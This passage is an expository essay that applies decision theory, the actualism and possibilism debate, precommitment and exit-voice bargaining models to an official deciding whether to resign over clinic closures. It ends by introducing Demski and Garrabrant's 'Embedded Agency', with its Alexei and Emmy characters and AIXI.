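The threshold depends heavily on numbers that are hard for her to estimate. If the chance of reform is 0.2 instead of 0.3, q has to exceed 75 per cent. If it is 0.1, staying never has a positive value, even for someone certain to leave on bad news. If it is 0.4, staying has a positive value for anyone with any chance of leaving. An official who is slightly too hopeful about the minister can therefore decide to stay when she shouldn't, even if she judges her own character perfectly.

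Some reasons why q might be low are mundane, such as a mortgage, a pension that improves every year, or children settled in a school. Others come from how the job changes her. She makes friends at the ministry, learns to see the budget as her colleagues do, and comes to think of the clinics as a line in a spreadsheet. She may also fall into what the former American official James Thomson called the "effectiveness trap", keeping quiet now to have influence later.

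Sebo and Paul (2021), in *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience*, call an experience transformative when it teaches people something they could not have learned without it and also changes what they fundamentally care about. They discuss a young person who wants to do good and is considering a job in finance. She might lose her commitment to giving, or keep it but come to think that she needs to spend more on herself. Even then, she might not know whether she had learned something or was rationalising desires she had picked up from her new surroundings.

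She could estimate q from what happened to other people, but they may differ from her in ways she cannot see. Her own behaviour in earlier jobs is also some evidence, unless the new job differs in a way that matters. MacAskill takes the risk of corruption by colleagues seriously, and suggests trying a lucrative career for a year or two to find out how great the risk is. Sebo and Paul object that such a trial may teach her little unless it also changes her. In the example, the first period may reduce q while she is waiting for the news.

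This weakens the case for staying, which relied on staying being easier to reverse than resigning. Resigning is hard to reverse because the ministry will fill her post, but staying is also hard to reverse if, a year from now, she no longer wants to resign. Someone who expects to drift that far also has an option-value argument for leaving, since leaving preserves her ability to judge the ministry by her present standards.

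It isn't obvious that she should care only about her present standards. Sebo and Paul contrast two views but don't settle which is right. On the first, she acts on her current preferences and treats later ones as facts to plan around. On the second, she gives equal weight to the preferences she expects to have, at least if she expects to be as informed and rational then as now. Suppose she now rates staying on after bad news at −5 but expects that, after a year inside, she would rate it at +5. With equal weights this averages 0, the same as leaving, so staying for the first period is worth 2 whatever she does later, and drift is no longer an argument against it. That seems suspect, because the ministry would have produced the approval that justifies joining it. But always ignoring later preferences would have stopped many people from maturing.

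### What she would do and what she could do

Suppose the official could leave after bad news but is sure that she wouldn't. The best plan, staying now and leaving if the news is bad, is worth 2, but she won't carry it out. Leaving now is worth 0, and staying for good is worth −1.5.

Philosophers have argued about this structure since the 1970s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) credits the original case to Holly Smith, who published it in 1978 as Holly Goldman. In a common version, from Jackson and Pargetter's *Oughts, options, and actualism* (1986), Professor Procrastinate is invited to review a book. It would be best if he accepted and wrote the review, second best if he declined and someone else wrote it, and worst if he accepted and wrote nothing. He could write the review if he accepted, but he wouldn't.

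According to *actualism*, he should decline, because declining would actually lead to a better outcome than accepting. According to *possibilism*, he should accept, because accepting is part of the best series of actions he can perform. An actualist would therefore tell the official to resign now, while a possibilist would tell her to stay and then leave if she gets bad news.

Actualism appears to imply that Procrastinate has duties he cannot all fulfil. He ought to say no, but he also ought to say yes and then write the review, since that would be better. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes Jackson and Pargetter's answer that he ought to say no only because he would not write the review if he said yes. If he did say yes and write it, he would no longer have a duty to say no. He can therefore do everything he ought to do, though he would have to become more reliable.

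Timmerman and Cohen mention another complaint, that actualism lets people escape obligations. Procrastinate seems to be excused from a duty because he is the sort of person who would neglect it. An official could likewise avoid a difficult year of work on the clinics by arguing that she would only become complacent. Under possibilism she has no such excuse, but if she follows it and becomes complacent as she predicted, she ends up with −1.5, so a friend who knows her well would be unkind to recommend it.

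The two views disagree only about what she could do but wouldn't. If her right to live in the country depends on the ministry job, she may be unable to leave, and then a possibilist will also exclude "stay, then leave" from her options. So it matters whether she is predicting that she will be too weak to leave or reporting that she can't, and people are not always honest with themselves about which it is.

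Writers on both sides generally assume that there is a fact about what a person would freely do, but for the official there may be only a probability. *Probabilism* offers a third view for an open future, in which such choices are not settled in advance. The use of q in the example is similar. She can use q to work out what to expect from staying, but not to decide whether she may cite her own weakness as a reason to leave.

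*Securitism*, one of the alternatives Timmerman and Cohen name, is more practical. Roughly, the options that count are those a person can ensure by what she decides now. If forming a firm intention today would lead the official to leave the ministry next year, then "stay, then leave" is one of her options. If she would give up the intention by spring, it isn't, and she has to find another way to secure it.

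### Naive, sophisticated and resolute members

*Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), by the economist Robert Strotz, studies people who plan their spending and saving and later prefer to abandon the plan. A person may plan today to start saving next year, then revise the plan when next year comes, even though nothing unexpected has happened.

Putting off a resignation can work in the same way. Suppose resigning is worth −4 to the official in the month she does it, because of lost salary and awkward conversations, and 6 afterwards. Suppose she also counts anything later than the present month at half its value. Resigning today is worth −4 + 3, or −1, so she doesn't. Resigning next month is worth −2 + 3, or 1, so she plans to do that. When next month arrives, the sums are the same, so she puts it off again, without ever deciding to stay for good.

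Economists call a person *naive* if she doesn't foresee this. In the main example, the naive official assumes that she will leave if the news is bad, calculates that staying is worth 2, and ends up with −1.5. Naivety isn't always harmful, because some people do leave when they said they would. But a naive member never asks how likely that is, and she will keep calling her position temporary long after it has stopped being so.

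A *sophisticated* person predicts her later choices and picks the best plan she will actually carry out. Strotz called this consistent planning. The sophisticated official who expects to drift resigns now and gets 0. Her choice is sound if her prediction is right, and it agrees with actualism. But an official who leaves because she expects to weaken will never find out whether she would have. If enough conscientious members reason this way, they will leave the ministry to people who don't worry about being corrupted.

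Foresight alone does not prevent the monthly postponement, either. A sophisticated official knows that she will not resign next month, so her choice today is between resigning at once, worth −1, and never resigning, worth 0. She stays, knowing that she will never resign. She would sign a binding agreement today to resign next month, because that is still worth 1.

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended another possibility in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A *resolute* chooser makes a plan and carries it out because she made it, even where she would choose differently if she started afresh. The resolute official stays for the first period, leaves on bad news and gets the full 2. McClennen argued that this can be rational, since a sophisticated chooser does worse by her own standards when she gives up a better plan only because she expects not to follow it.

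McClennen's critics ask why the official should keep to the plan once the bad news has arrived. She already has whatever benefit the plan brought her, and if staying now looks better to her, her earlier decision seems a weak reason to leave. McClennen can answer that people who keep to their plans do better over a lifetime than people who reconsider them at every step. This is fairly convincing if she is only postponing her departure, because she still agrees that she should leave and has trouble only with the date. It is much less convincing if a year in the ministry has changed her values. She would then have to give up something she now cares about for the sake of the person she used to be, and she may no longer be disposed to honor that person's commitments.

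Resoluteness can also go wrong when the official learns something new. She may discover that closing the rural clinics would pay for ambulances that save more lives than the clinics do. A resolute official needs to distinguish news like this, which ought to change her plan, from the gradual influence of agreeable colleagues, even though both will feel like understanding the problem better.

### Binding oneself in advance

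Someone who doubts her own resolve can arrange for other people or circumstances to hold her to a decision. Jon Elster made Ulysses the standard example in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). In Homer's story, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew plug their ears with wax and tie him to the mast, and tells them to tie him tighter if he begs for release. He hears the song and survives, whereas a naive captain would drown and a merely sophisticated one would take another route and miss the song.

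A member can do the equivalent by setting a resignation rule in advance. Before or soon after she joins, the official writes down the events that would make her leave and the date by which she will check whether they have happened. She can tell her friends, so that breaking the rule would embarrass her, or give one of them a signed letter. She can also keep a year's salary in the bank and stay in touch with the university. MacAskill suggests similar measures for people who fear that rich colleagues will corrupt them, such as publicly declaring how much they mean to give or signing a deed that legally binds them to give it.

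In the example, such measures work by raising q, the official's chance of leaving on bad news. When q is 30 per cent, staying is worth −0.45 and she should leave. If a public promise raises q to 60 per cent, staying is worth 0.6, so she should be willing to give up anything less than 0.6 to make the promise. An official who already has a 95 per cent chance of leaving gains very little from the promise and may regret the lost flexibility.

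Ulysses had advantages that an official in a ministry lacks. He knew where the Sirens were, the danger ended once his ship had passed them, and his crew could not hear the song. The official can drift at any point in a thirty-year career, and the colleagues best placed to hold her to her promise have heard the same arguments she has. She may also bind herself to the wrong thing, since she has to write the rule when she knows least about the ministry. Decision theory has a separate literature on the more general question of choosing a policy before the facts are known.

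Gradual change is particularly hard to guard against. In "Schelling fences on slippery slopes" (2012), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines offering Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him one per cent less reluctant to commit murder. The offer seems good, because a 99 per cent Gandhi is still very peaceful and could do a great deal of good with the money. But he will find the next pill slightly easier to accept, and the one after that easier still, until a series of decisions that each seemed reasonable to him has made him a murderer.

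Alexander's remedy is for the original Gandhi to choose a limit, say five pills, and swear to keep to it. After taking five, though, Gandhi could decide that ten would have been a more sensible limit. If he doesn't trust his oath, he can give his most valued possessions to a friend, who will destroy them if he takes a sixth pill. The number five is arbitrary and works as a fence only because he has singled it out. Alexander draws here on the economist Thomas Schelling's idea that people who cannot communicate may coordinate by choosing a conspicuous meeting place.

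"I will resign if the ministry becomes too callous" is a poor rule for the official, because her idea of callousness will shift with the ministry's. "I will resign if I have to sign a figure that I know to be false" is better. But a ministry can behave very badly without asking her to sign a false figure, and she may take the unbroken rule as proof that all is well. Setting a fixed date to review the whole decision covers more cases, although her standards may have shifted by then.

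She also needs to put the fence well before the point at which staying stops being worthwhile. Suppose each year repeats the earlier example, and her chance of leaving on bad news starts at 80 per cent and falls by ten points a year. After four years it is 40 per cent, just below the threshold, so on this calculation she should resign. But by then she will probably ignore good reasons for resigning. If her rule is to leave after two or three years, she gives up some of the possible benefit of staying but is much more likely to follow the rule.

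Someone still has to decide whether the rule's conditions have been met. If the official decides alone, she can reinterpret them, and if she asks a colleague, his standards may have drifted further than hers. A friend who has never worked at the ministry will judge by standards closer to her original ones, but he knows only what she tells him. She could give him the letter and a list of questions, written in her first week, to ask her every year.

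## Staying or leaving as bargaining with the leadership

A calculation that treats the minister's behaviour as fixed leaves out the official's leverage over him. Each chooses based on what the other is likely to do, and game theory is the usual tool for analysing such choices.

### Objecting, yielding and leaving

*An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) turns Hirschman's framework into a short game between a citizen and a government. The paper applies the game to taxation, foreign aid and the growth of democracy, not to resignations, but the same rules work with an official in place of the citizen and her minister in place of the government.

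Before the game starts, the leadership has taken a benefit worth 1 from the member. Here the benefit is the forty clinics, which are worth 1 to the official if they stay open and 1 to the minister if he closes them. The member moves first. If she leaves, she gets her exit payoff, E, and the leadership keeps the 1. If she stays and says nothing, she gets 0 and the leadership gets 1 + L, where L is the value to the leadership of a member who stays. She can also object, which lowers her payoff by c, and the leadership then responds. If it yields, she gets 1 − c and it gets L. If it ignores her, she either leaves and gets E − c or stays and gets −c.

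Staying silently counts as 0, so E measures how much better off the official would be at the university than in a ministry that is closing the clinics. E is negative if she would rather keep her job even with the clinics closing. L is small if the minister can easily replace her.

Clark, Golder and Golder solve the game by *backward induction*, which means working out the last decision first and then asking what someone who foresees it would do one step earlier. Suppose that c is 0.2, L is 1.5 and E is 0.3. An official whose objection has failed gets 0.1 if she leaves and −0.2 if she stays, so she would leave. The minister foresees this and would yield, because he gets 1.5 if he yields and only 1 if he ignores her and she leaves. The official foresees that he would yield, so she expects 0.8 from objecting, compared with 0.3 from leaving without objecting and 0 from staying silent. She therefore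 objects, the minister keeps the clinics open, and she stays in her job.

Different values of E and L lead to quite different results, even with the same cost of objecting.

| The official's position | L | E | Would the minister yield? | What she does | Her payoff | His payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed, with a fair job offer | 1.5 | 0.3 | Yes | Objects and stays | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Needed, with an excellent offer | 1.5 | 0.9 | Yes | Leaves at once | 0.9 | 1 |
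| Needed, with nowhere to go | 1.5 | −0.1 | No | Stays silent | 0 | 2.5 |
| Not needed, with a fair offer | 0.8 | 0.3 | No | Leaves at once | 0.3 | 1 |

The official with the excellent offer could save the clinics but doesn't, because a successful objection would be worth 0.8 to her and the new job is worth 0.9. Clark, Golder and Golder find the same pattern in wealthy parents like those in Hirschman's school example.

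The official with nowhere to go would stay even if the minister ignored her, because staying gives her −0.2 and leaving after a failed protest gives her −0.3. He can therefore safely ignore her, and she would only lose 0.2 by objecting. If he believed that she always carries out her threats, even at a loss, he would yield to her too. The official whom the minister doesn't need would leave if he ignored her, so her threat is credible, but he would let her go because closing the clinics is worth 1 to him and keeping her is worth 0.8.

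So a member has influence in this game only if she can credibly threaten to leave and the leadership needs her. A job offer makes an official's threat credible, but it doesn't make the minister need her. She also loses this influence once she leaves, because the minister has already lost her and has no further reason to yield.

How much a leadership needs someone depends partly on how far ahead it looks, so a minister who expects to lose his post soon may not need anyone. In a version of their model about taxes, Clark, Golder and Golder let investors respond to a tax rise by moving their money, which takes a year. The government gives up the higher rate only if it values next year's revenue enough. If the rates are 20 and 30 per cent, a pound next year must be worth at least a third of a pound now to the government.

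The game leaves out anything the official might do after she has left. Suppose she would testify to parliament, and this would lower the minister's payoff from 1 to 0.7 if he let her go. Even a minister who values her at only 0.8 would then yield. The prospect of outside pressure can therefore give her leverage, as being hard to replace does, provided the minister believes she would really testify once she had a new job and less to gain from the fight.

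Clark, Golder and Golder also define exit broadly, as any withdrawal of loyalty, including abstaining in an election or putting less effort into work. This makes their conclusion that voice is useless without exit easier to accept, but also less striking. An official who can't afford to resign may still be able to stop working late on the closure plan, which counts as exit under this definition.

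We also can't tell from the game whether the leadership *should* yield, because the benefit it took away could have been an unfair privilege. An official with a good offer and rare skills could use the same leverage to protect her own department's budget at the expense of the clinics.

### Why powerful members may be silent

In the game so far, the minister takes the benefit without considering how the official will react. Clark, Golder and Golder add an earlier move, in which the leadership decides whether to take the benefit, and a loss to the leadership if the member objects. A minister who needs the official and knows about her job offer will leave the clinics open. With L at 1.5, he gets 1.5 if he does nothing. If he tries to close the clinics, he gets 1.5 minus the embarrassment of her objection, or 1 if her offer is so good that she would leave at once.

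The official then has influence but never uses it in public. Someone counting memos and protests would conclude that she is passive, and could not distinguish her from a colleague who is silent because nobody would listen. Clark, Golder and Golder think this undermines a lot of research on lobbying, which treats more intense lobbying as a sign of more influence. For the same reason, a leadership may depend heavily on a quiet staff. But if the staff have nowhere else to go, the leadership can ignore them whether it needs them or not.

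In the game, nobody ever objects when everyone knows everything and the leadership can look ahead. Real people object constantly, often to no effect, which Clark, Golder and Golder explain by making the players unsure about each other. Suppose the official with the fair offer doesn't know whether the minister values her at 1.5 or 0.8. Objecting is worth 0.8 to her if he yields and 0.1 if he doesn't, compared with 0.3 for leaving straight away. She should object if she thinks there is at least a 29 per cent chance that he will yield. At those odds, most objections could fail even though the officials were right to try.

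An official with no outside offer can benefit if the minister is unsure whether she would leave. Suppose he values her at 1.5 and she would object whether or not she was prepared to leave. Yielding gives him 1.5. Ignoring her gives him 1 if she leaves and 2.5 if she was bluffing, so he should yield if he thinks there is at least a two-thirds chance that she would leave. Clark, Golder and Golder advise people without a credible exit not to reveal that they lack one, so an official might avoid mentioning a large new mortgage at work.

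A leadership that needs its members gains nothing by keeping them unsure whether it does. Some members who would have objected and got their way will leave instead, because they think objecting is pointless.

### What an outside option adds to a bargain

The leadership in this game can return either everything or nothing. In many disputes the two sides could compromise, which raises the question of how much an outside option improves the terms.

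Suppose two people can share 100 if they agree on how to divide it, and one of them has an alternative worth 30. A common method treats the 30 as her *disagreement point*, what she gets while there is no agreement. It applies the solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, which in a simple case like this gives each side its disagreement payoff and half of what is left. She gets 30 plus half of the remaining 70, or 65, and the other person gets 35.

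*An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) argued that economists had often been naive in treating what a person could get by leaving as her starting point in a bargain. Suppose two people are dividing 100, and one of them could get 30 by leaving for good. The conventional method gives her the 30 plus half of the remaining 70, which makes 65. However, if both are equally patient, take turns making offers and lose by delay, they will settle at about 50 each. Her threat to leave unless she gets 65 isn't credible, because she would get 20 less by leaving than by accepting 50. According to this *outside option principle*, her option to leave should affect the deal only if she would really take it. The paper's laboratory results fitted this principle better than they fitted the conventional method.

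An outside option still matters if it is good enough. If hers is worth 60, she will refuse 50, and the other person has to offer her 60, but no more, to keep her. Under the method that Binmore and colleagues criticized, she would get 80.

Whether a benefit belongs in a side's disagreement point or is an outside option depends on whether that side receives it while the bargaining continues. Wickelgren (2004), in *On the Misuse of the Nash Bargaining Solution in Law and Economics*, gives the example of a woman selling her house. She enjoys living there while she negotiates, so that benefit belongs in her disagreement point. She can accept another buyer's bid only by ending the talks with the current one, so the other bid is an outside option.

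Wickelgren also discusses a simplified version of an Oklahoma lawsuit. A mining company has promised to restore a farm's topsoil. The work would cost $30,000 but is worth only $8,000 to the farmer. If a court lets him insist on it, the company will want to pay him to give up that right. If they split the gain equally, he would get $19,000, which is his $8,000 plus half of the $22,000 saved. Wickelgren thinks the company need offer only $8,000, because the farmer gets nothing from his right until the soil is restored, and by then he has nothing left to sell. The company can wait because it spends nothing during the delay. A coal supplier with a continuing contract is in a stronger position, since it earns money from each delivery while it negotiates over ending the contract.

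This suggests that the official's offer from the university may be worth less in a negotiation than she thinks. It protects her from any deal worse than the university job, but it doesn't entitle her to half of what remains above that. If she could teach there on unpaid leave while she and the minister were still arguing, and return when they agreed, the same post would be part of her disagreement point and would improve her terms directly. The minister can wait, as the mining company could, if the clinics are closing during the talks, but he has a reason to settle quickly if he must suspend the closures until they agree.

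Whether the principle holds depends on who can leave and when. Wickelgren's argument requires that the company can make another offer before the farmer can enforce his right. Binmore and colleagues let both players opt out, but only when rejecting a proposal. *On the Outside-Option Principle with One-Sided Options* reports that the results differ when only one side can opt out. In *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, Abreu and Manea study a seller facing two buyers, one who values the good at h and one who values it less, at l. The principle predicts a price of h/2 or l, whichever is higher. If the values are 100 and 30, the predicted price is 50, but they show that rational play could lead to any price from 50 to 100, sometimes after a costly delay. The prediction holds under further restrictions on how the players behave.

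An option worth 0.3 wins the whole benefit in the game of objecting and leaving, while one worth 30 out of 100 changes nothing here, because the two games differ in what the member could do without the option. A bargainer with no alternative still gets 50, because nobody gets anything until she agrees. The official with nowhere to go gets 0, because the minister can close the clinics without her agreement. If the minister needed her signature on the closure orders, she would be much closer to the bargainer, and a modest job offer would matter less. Most officials are somewhere in between, able to delay or complicate a plan but not to veto it.

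### Organising and loyalty

Members can sometimes strengthen their bargaining position by organising. The central decision in Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* (2006) is whether to do so. The leadership makes unorganised members a take-it-or-leave-it offer that gives them just enough to stop them leaving. If members go to the effort of organising, they bargain over the policy and get what they would have got by leaving, plus half of the two sides' combined gain from avoiding a split.

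Let the total value of staying together be 1. Suppose that if the members left, they would get 0.3 and the leadership 0.1. The surplus from staying is then 0.6. Organised members get half of it plus their exit payoff, or 0.6 in total, while unorganised members get only their exit payoff of 0.3. Organising therefore gains them 0.3, so it is worth doing if the effort takes 0.25 off their payoff. Now let the members' exit payoff rise to 0.5. Organised members would get 0.7 and unorganised ones 0.5. Organising now gains them only 0.2, which is less than the 0.25 it takes, so they stop organising.

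Gehlbach uses this to explain why writers on exit and voice have contradicted each other. A better exit strengthens members who have already organised, but gives other members less reason to organise. The example also shows that silence is a poor measure of how members are doing. After the change, they have no organised voice but are better off, with 0.5 instead of the 0.35 they had left after organising.

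If the leadership would do nearly as well without its members, they gain less from organised bargaining and are less likely to attempt it. Gehlbach suggests this partly explains why many Russian workers in the 1990s quietly put up with months of unpaid wages. Late payment was concentrated among employers who dominated the local labour market and had little to fear from workers leaving.

Gehlbach treats the exit payoff as a disagreement point, although members who leave a state or a ministry usually can't continue the negotiation. Under the outside option principle, organised members would get half of the total whether their exit was worth 0.3 or 0.4. A modest exit option would then not strengthen the voice of members who are already organised. But it would weaken the incentive to organise even more than in Gehlbach's model, because any increase in the unorganised members' payoff would reduce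 the gain from organising by the same amount.

Gehlbach also distinguishes two kinds of loyalty. One is an "exit tax", a reluctance that makes leaving feel worse. Suppose loyalty in the example cuts the members' exit payoff from 0.5 to 0.3. They now organise and speak up, as Hirschman expected, but they end with 0.35 instead of 0.5. Their attachment has allowed the leadership to offer them less, and they have to take on the burden of a campaign to recover part of the loss. The other kind is a "voice subsidy", a sense of duty that makes campaigning less of a burden. If it cuts the burden of organising from 0.25 to 0.1, members whose exit is worth 0.3 end with 0.5 instead of 0.35. A minister is therefore likely to treat an official who says she is too loyal to resign rather differently from one who says she is too loyal to keep quiet.

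Leaders can try to change how hard it is for members to organise or leave. In Gehlbach's model, they always gain from making it harder to organise, leaving aside any losses from the repression itself, because they do better when members are unorganised. Blocking exit is riskier because it can give members a reason to organise. Cutting the members' exit payoff from 0.5 to 0.3 could in principle let the leadership keep 0.7 instead of 0.5, but it keeps only 0.4 if the members organise in response. A leadership that blocks exit would therefore also want to suppress voice, and if it can't, it may prefer to leave exit open.

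This fits the policy Hirschman attributed to Castro, but not perfectly. Gehlbach assumes that all members are alike, so the leadership always offers them enough to stay and nobody leaves. Castro gained from departures because the people most likely to protest were also the most willing to go. To capture this, the model would need members who differ, which Gehlbach lists among the additions still to be made.

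### When a way out weakens the group

Better exit options never hurt the members in Gehlbach's model, but they can hurt members who have to keep one another in line. *Valuing Exit Options* (Bednar 2006) studies federations, in which each government gains if all of them follow the common rules but would like to cheat a little itself. Nobody can observe cheating exactly, so when things look bad enough, the governments punish one another by complying less for a while, as in a trade war. This hurts all of them, including the punishers, and the fear of it keeps cheating down.

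In Bednar's numerical example, three governments face a punishment that lowers each one's payoff by 2, and each holds back a ninth of what it should contribute. By the same formula, a punishment of 1 would double that to two-ninths. The governments do better in ordinary times if the punishment is severe. But a government with an alternative to the federation may leave when the punishment starts, so the federation can use only punishments mild enough to keep everyone in, and governments hold back more.

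An exit option's effect on its holders therefore depends on how good it is. A very bad one changes nothing, because nobody would use it even during a punishment. If it is somewhat better, the federation survives by using milder punishments, but every member is worse off. If it is better still, though not as good as a well-run federation, no punishment is mild enough, so the federation breaks up and its members end up with less than they could have had together. They gain from the option only when it is better than the federation at its best. Bednar concludes that members whose alternatives are worse than this should make leaving as unattractive as they can.

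Bednar's model is about governments and assumes they all have the same exit option, but the argument seems to carry over to a group of dissenting colleagues. Suppose six officials agree to refuse all overtime until the minister reconsiders, and to stand by anyone he disciplines. This will be unpleasant for months. If each has a tolerable job offer, each may take it when the pressure starts, and the others, expecting this, may never begin the protest. An official who gets a job offer to strengthen her own bargaining position could therefore weaken the group's. The danger is greatest when the offer is mediocre, since an excellent one would at least leave her better off.

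Wickelgren, in *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining*, describes another way an option can hurt the person who has it. A seller doesn't know how much a buyer values a good. A buyer who values it little would normally show this by holding out. If the seller can end the talks and sell elsewhere, holding out becomes a less useful signal, buyers who value the good highly no longer always accept at once, and the seller does worse. Here too the option does harm because the other side knows about it, so a member with a mediocre outside offer might sometimes do better to turn it down publicly.

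### Voting for change and leaving in protest

Members of some systems can vote as well as object. *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares leaving with voting for people who own shares in polluting companies. A company can stop causing harm h by spending d on clean technology, so cleaning up is good for society when h is greater than d. Some investors care about other people and give others' welfare a weight λ between 0 and 1, compared with 1 for their own.

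Suppose that each of r investors owns an equal share of the company. If it cleans up, each loses d/r, and the other investors lose the rest of d between them. An investor who votes as if her vote will decide the matter chooses the clean technology if

−d/r + λ[h − (1 − 1/r)d] > 0.

When r is very large, her own loss is close to zero, and what remains is positive whenever h is greater than d, however small λ is. So a majority who care even slightly about others will vote for exactly the changes that are worth making.

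Broccardo and colleagues illustrate this with DuPont, which decided in 1984 not to incinerate a toxic chemical that it was putting into the Ohio River. Incineration would have cost about $19 million and prevented harm worth about $350 million. An investor with a diversified portfolio of $500,000 would have lost about 19 cents. To vote for incineration, she would only have to prefer a gain to society of $331 million to 19 cents of her own. A family that owned about a fifth of the company, as the Bronfmans did, would have lost $3.8 million, and might have voted to pollute. (Broccardo and colleagues have no evidence that the family took part in the decision.)

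Selling the shares works less well. Other investors buy them at a slightly lower price, which undoes much of the pressure. The seller also bears the cost of holding less profitable companies herself, whereas a successful vote spreads the cost across all shareholders. If all companies faced DuPont's choice, nobody would sell unless some investors gave others' welfare a weight of at least about 0.04. Even then, some companies would stay dirty unless every investor cared that much. Each investor who sells makes selling more worthwhile for the next, so a campaign may achieve nothing until it reaches a certain size and then grow quickly.

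People may also leave when they shouldn't. Someone deciding whether to sell her shares weighs her own loss against the harm she would prevent. When many others are selling too, her sale can lead more companies to clean up, at a total cost greater than her own loss, so she may join a campaign that makes companies spend more on cleaning up than the pollution costs. A voter who cares about everyone affected counts the full cost of the cleanup.

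These results depend on the strong assumptions that the vote is binding, that everyone knows h and d, and that voters care about the other shareholders' money as well as the pollution. Voters who cared only about pollution would support cleaning up at any price. If most investors are entirely selfish, voting achieves nothing and selling is at least as effective. The model also makes divestment somewhat more effective by assuming that investors can publicly commit to selling. In practice, they would be tempted to buy back the profitable dirty shares once some companies had cleaned up.

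A ministry doesn't hold votes on its policies, and the official's memo binds nobody. The argument for voice is therefore much stronger for members of a trade union, a political party or a university senate than for her. Even where members do vote, easy exit can undo the result. After shareholders vote to clean up a company, a selfish buyer who plans to make it dirty again can offer them slightly more than their shares are now worth. Each small shareholder will accept, because her sale is very unlikely to decide whether the takeover succeeds. American law now makes such takeovers harder when most shareholders oppose them.

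Broccardo and colleagues say less about workers, but expect refusing to work for polluters to succeed more often when the workers are hard to replace, as some highly qualified people are. If one employer dominates a labour market and enough workers refuse, it may find cleaning up cheaper than hiring from those who are left, in which case the workers who refused lose nothing by refusing. Here the employer needs a particular group of workers, much as a leadership may need a particular official.

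Broccardo and colleagues say the biggest limitation of their analysis is that it takes people's values as fixed. The model therefore leaves out the effect of a resignation that makes other people care about the clinics. Newspapers cover a vote perhaps twice, but they can cover an exit campaign every time somebody famous joins it. Broccardo and colleagues add that a determined minority can use such publicity for a bad cause as easily as for a good one.

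### Members who cannot leave

Schoppa's view that people with no way out have more reason to act together is also the most direct objection to the formal models. He considers getting members organised the difficult part of politics, and he thinks that Gehlbach's model and that of Clark, Golder and Golder make exit the source of all influence because they leave out how this happens. Clark, Golder and Golder say in a footnote that they are considering members who have no problem organising or have already solved it. Gehlbach includes a cost of organising but assumes that members will organise whenever doing so leaves them better off as a group.

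Schoppa takes an example from the political scientist Luis Medina, in which a dictator wonders whether he can safely charge five times as much for water. People can't stop drinking, and none of them can escape the charge alone, so their only hope is to protest together. Once a few begin, others see that enough people may join to make it work. Schoppa also points out that protest spreads through friendships and local organisations, which take years to form and weaken when people keep moving away. In Clark, Golder and Golder's game, the official with nowhere to go stays silent partly because she is the only official. In a real ministry she might have thirty colleagues in the same position, who have known one another for a decade.

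Some of this is already in Gehlbach's model, where a worse exit gives members more reason to organise. Voice can have power there even without an attractive exit. If members would get nothing by leaving and the leadership would get 0.1, organised members still receive 0.45. Gehlbach's members and leadership have a common interest in avoiding a split, although Schoppa describes both models as contests over a fixed total. But the organised members must have something the leadership wants from them. Thirty officials who can't afford to resign may still be able to slow the closures by refusing to cooperate.

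Members can also gain bargaining power by acting together, because a leadership that doesn't need any one of them may need them all. Suppose each of ten statisticians is worth 0.2 to the minister, and closing the clinics is worth 1. He would let any one of them go, but if all ten would stop work together, he would lose 2 and should yield. Clark, Golder and Golder would call this a credible exit by a group, since their definition of exit includes withdrawing support. To that extent they and Schoppa disagree about words, though Schoppa is right that their game doesn't explain how the ten came to trust one another. The threat can also involve an organisation that doesn't exist. *Voice and Bargaining Power* (2006) describes a market in which people gain bargaining power by naming other groups they could form, though they never form them.

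A deeper disagreement is about what the leadership knows. In the basic game, it knows what it took and what the member will do about it, so an objection can only remind it of a threat. Schoppa imagines a ruler who doubles the price of water, then triples it, and pulls back at the first signs of protest. Those signs show him how badly the charge is hurting people and how well they can organise, long before anyone could overthrow him. Schoppa also cites research finding that rulers of farming societies were more likely to set up councils where it was hard to judge how much tax the peasants could bear. These rulers wanted to hear complaints because they could not collect tax from ruined peasants.

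Clark, Golder and Golder imagine a leadership that has deliberately taken something. They recognise that Hirschman started from a different problem, a decline that the leadership hadn't intended and would want to fix if it knew. If the minister doesn't realise that closing the clinics will cause deaths, and would care if he did, a memo could change his mind even if the official who writes it will never resign. If he has read the figures and wants the money anyway, he will learn little from another memo. An official who isn't sure which kind of minister she has can start with the memo, since his answer will help her find out.

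Schoppa underplays the disadvantages of difficult exit. People who can't leave are easier to punish, and by Gehlbach's reasoning, a leadership that has trapped its members gains more from stopping them from organising. The official with a mortgage and no job offers may have good reason to join a protest but also be the most afraid of being seen there. Long friendships help only if enough colleagues trust each other to go first. Clark, Golder and Golder note that some people speak up without expecting to succeed, to show possible allies that they are willing to accept the consequences. That first protest may look like a failure if it is judged only by the minister's reply.

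## Judging the option of leaving from inside

In the exit game, Clark, Golder and Golder describe the official from outside. They assign values to leaving, objecting and staying silent, and she only has to pick the option with the highest value. A real official has to estimate those values herself, and what she knows about her own character makes this harder. If she is certain that she will stay, it is unclear what she is estimating when she tries to work out the value of leaving.

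Demski and Garrabrant, who work on the theory of artificial intelligence at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, survey difficulties of this kind for agents in general in *Embedded Agency* (2019). They do not discuss employees or ministries; this report applies their arguments to the official.

### Alexei and Emmy

Alexei, the first of their two characters, is playing a video game. He sees only the screen and acts only through the controller. He may not know which game he is playing, but he can hold the whole game in his head and work out what any series of button presses would do. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game and nothing that happens there can change how he thinks. The game is a function f that turns each action a into a score, and he chooses well by finding the a that makes f(a) largest.

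Emmy is part of the world she acts on. As Demski and Garrabrant put it, "Emmy is the universe poking itself." Her decision is a fact about that world, and since she will take only one action, it is unclear what makes it true that the other actions would have turned out worse. She is smaller than her world, so she cannot hold a complete model of it. She is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her, so events can change how she thinks, and the world may contain other things that reason as she does.

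Alexei is a dualistic agent and Emmy an embedded one. The standard mathematical model of a dualistic agent is AIXI, an idealised agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, so it can never be part of an environment it considers.

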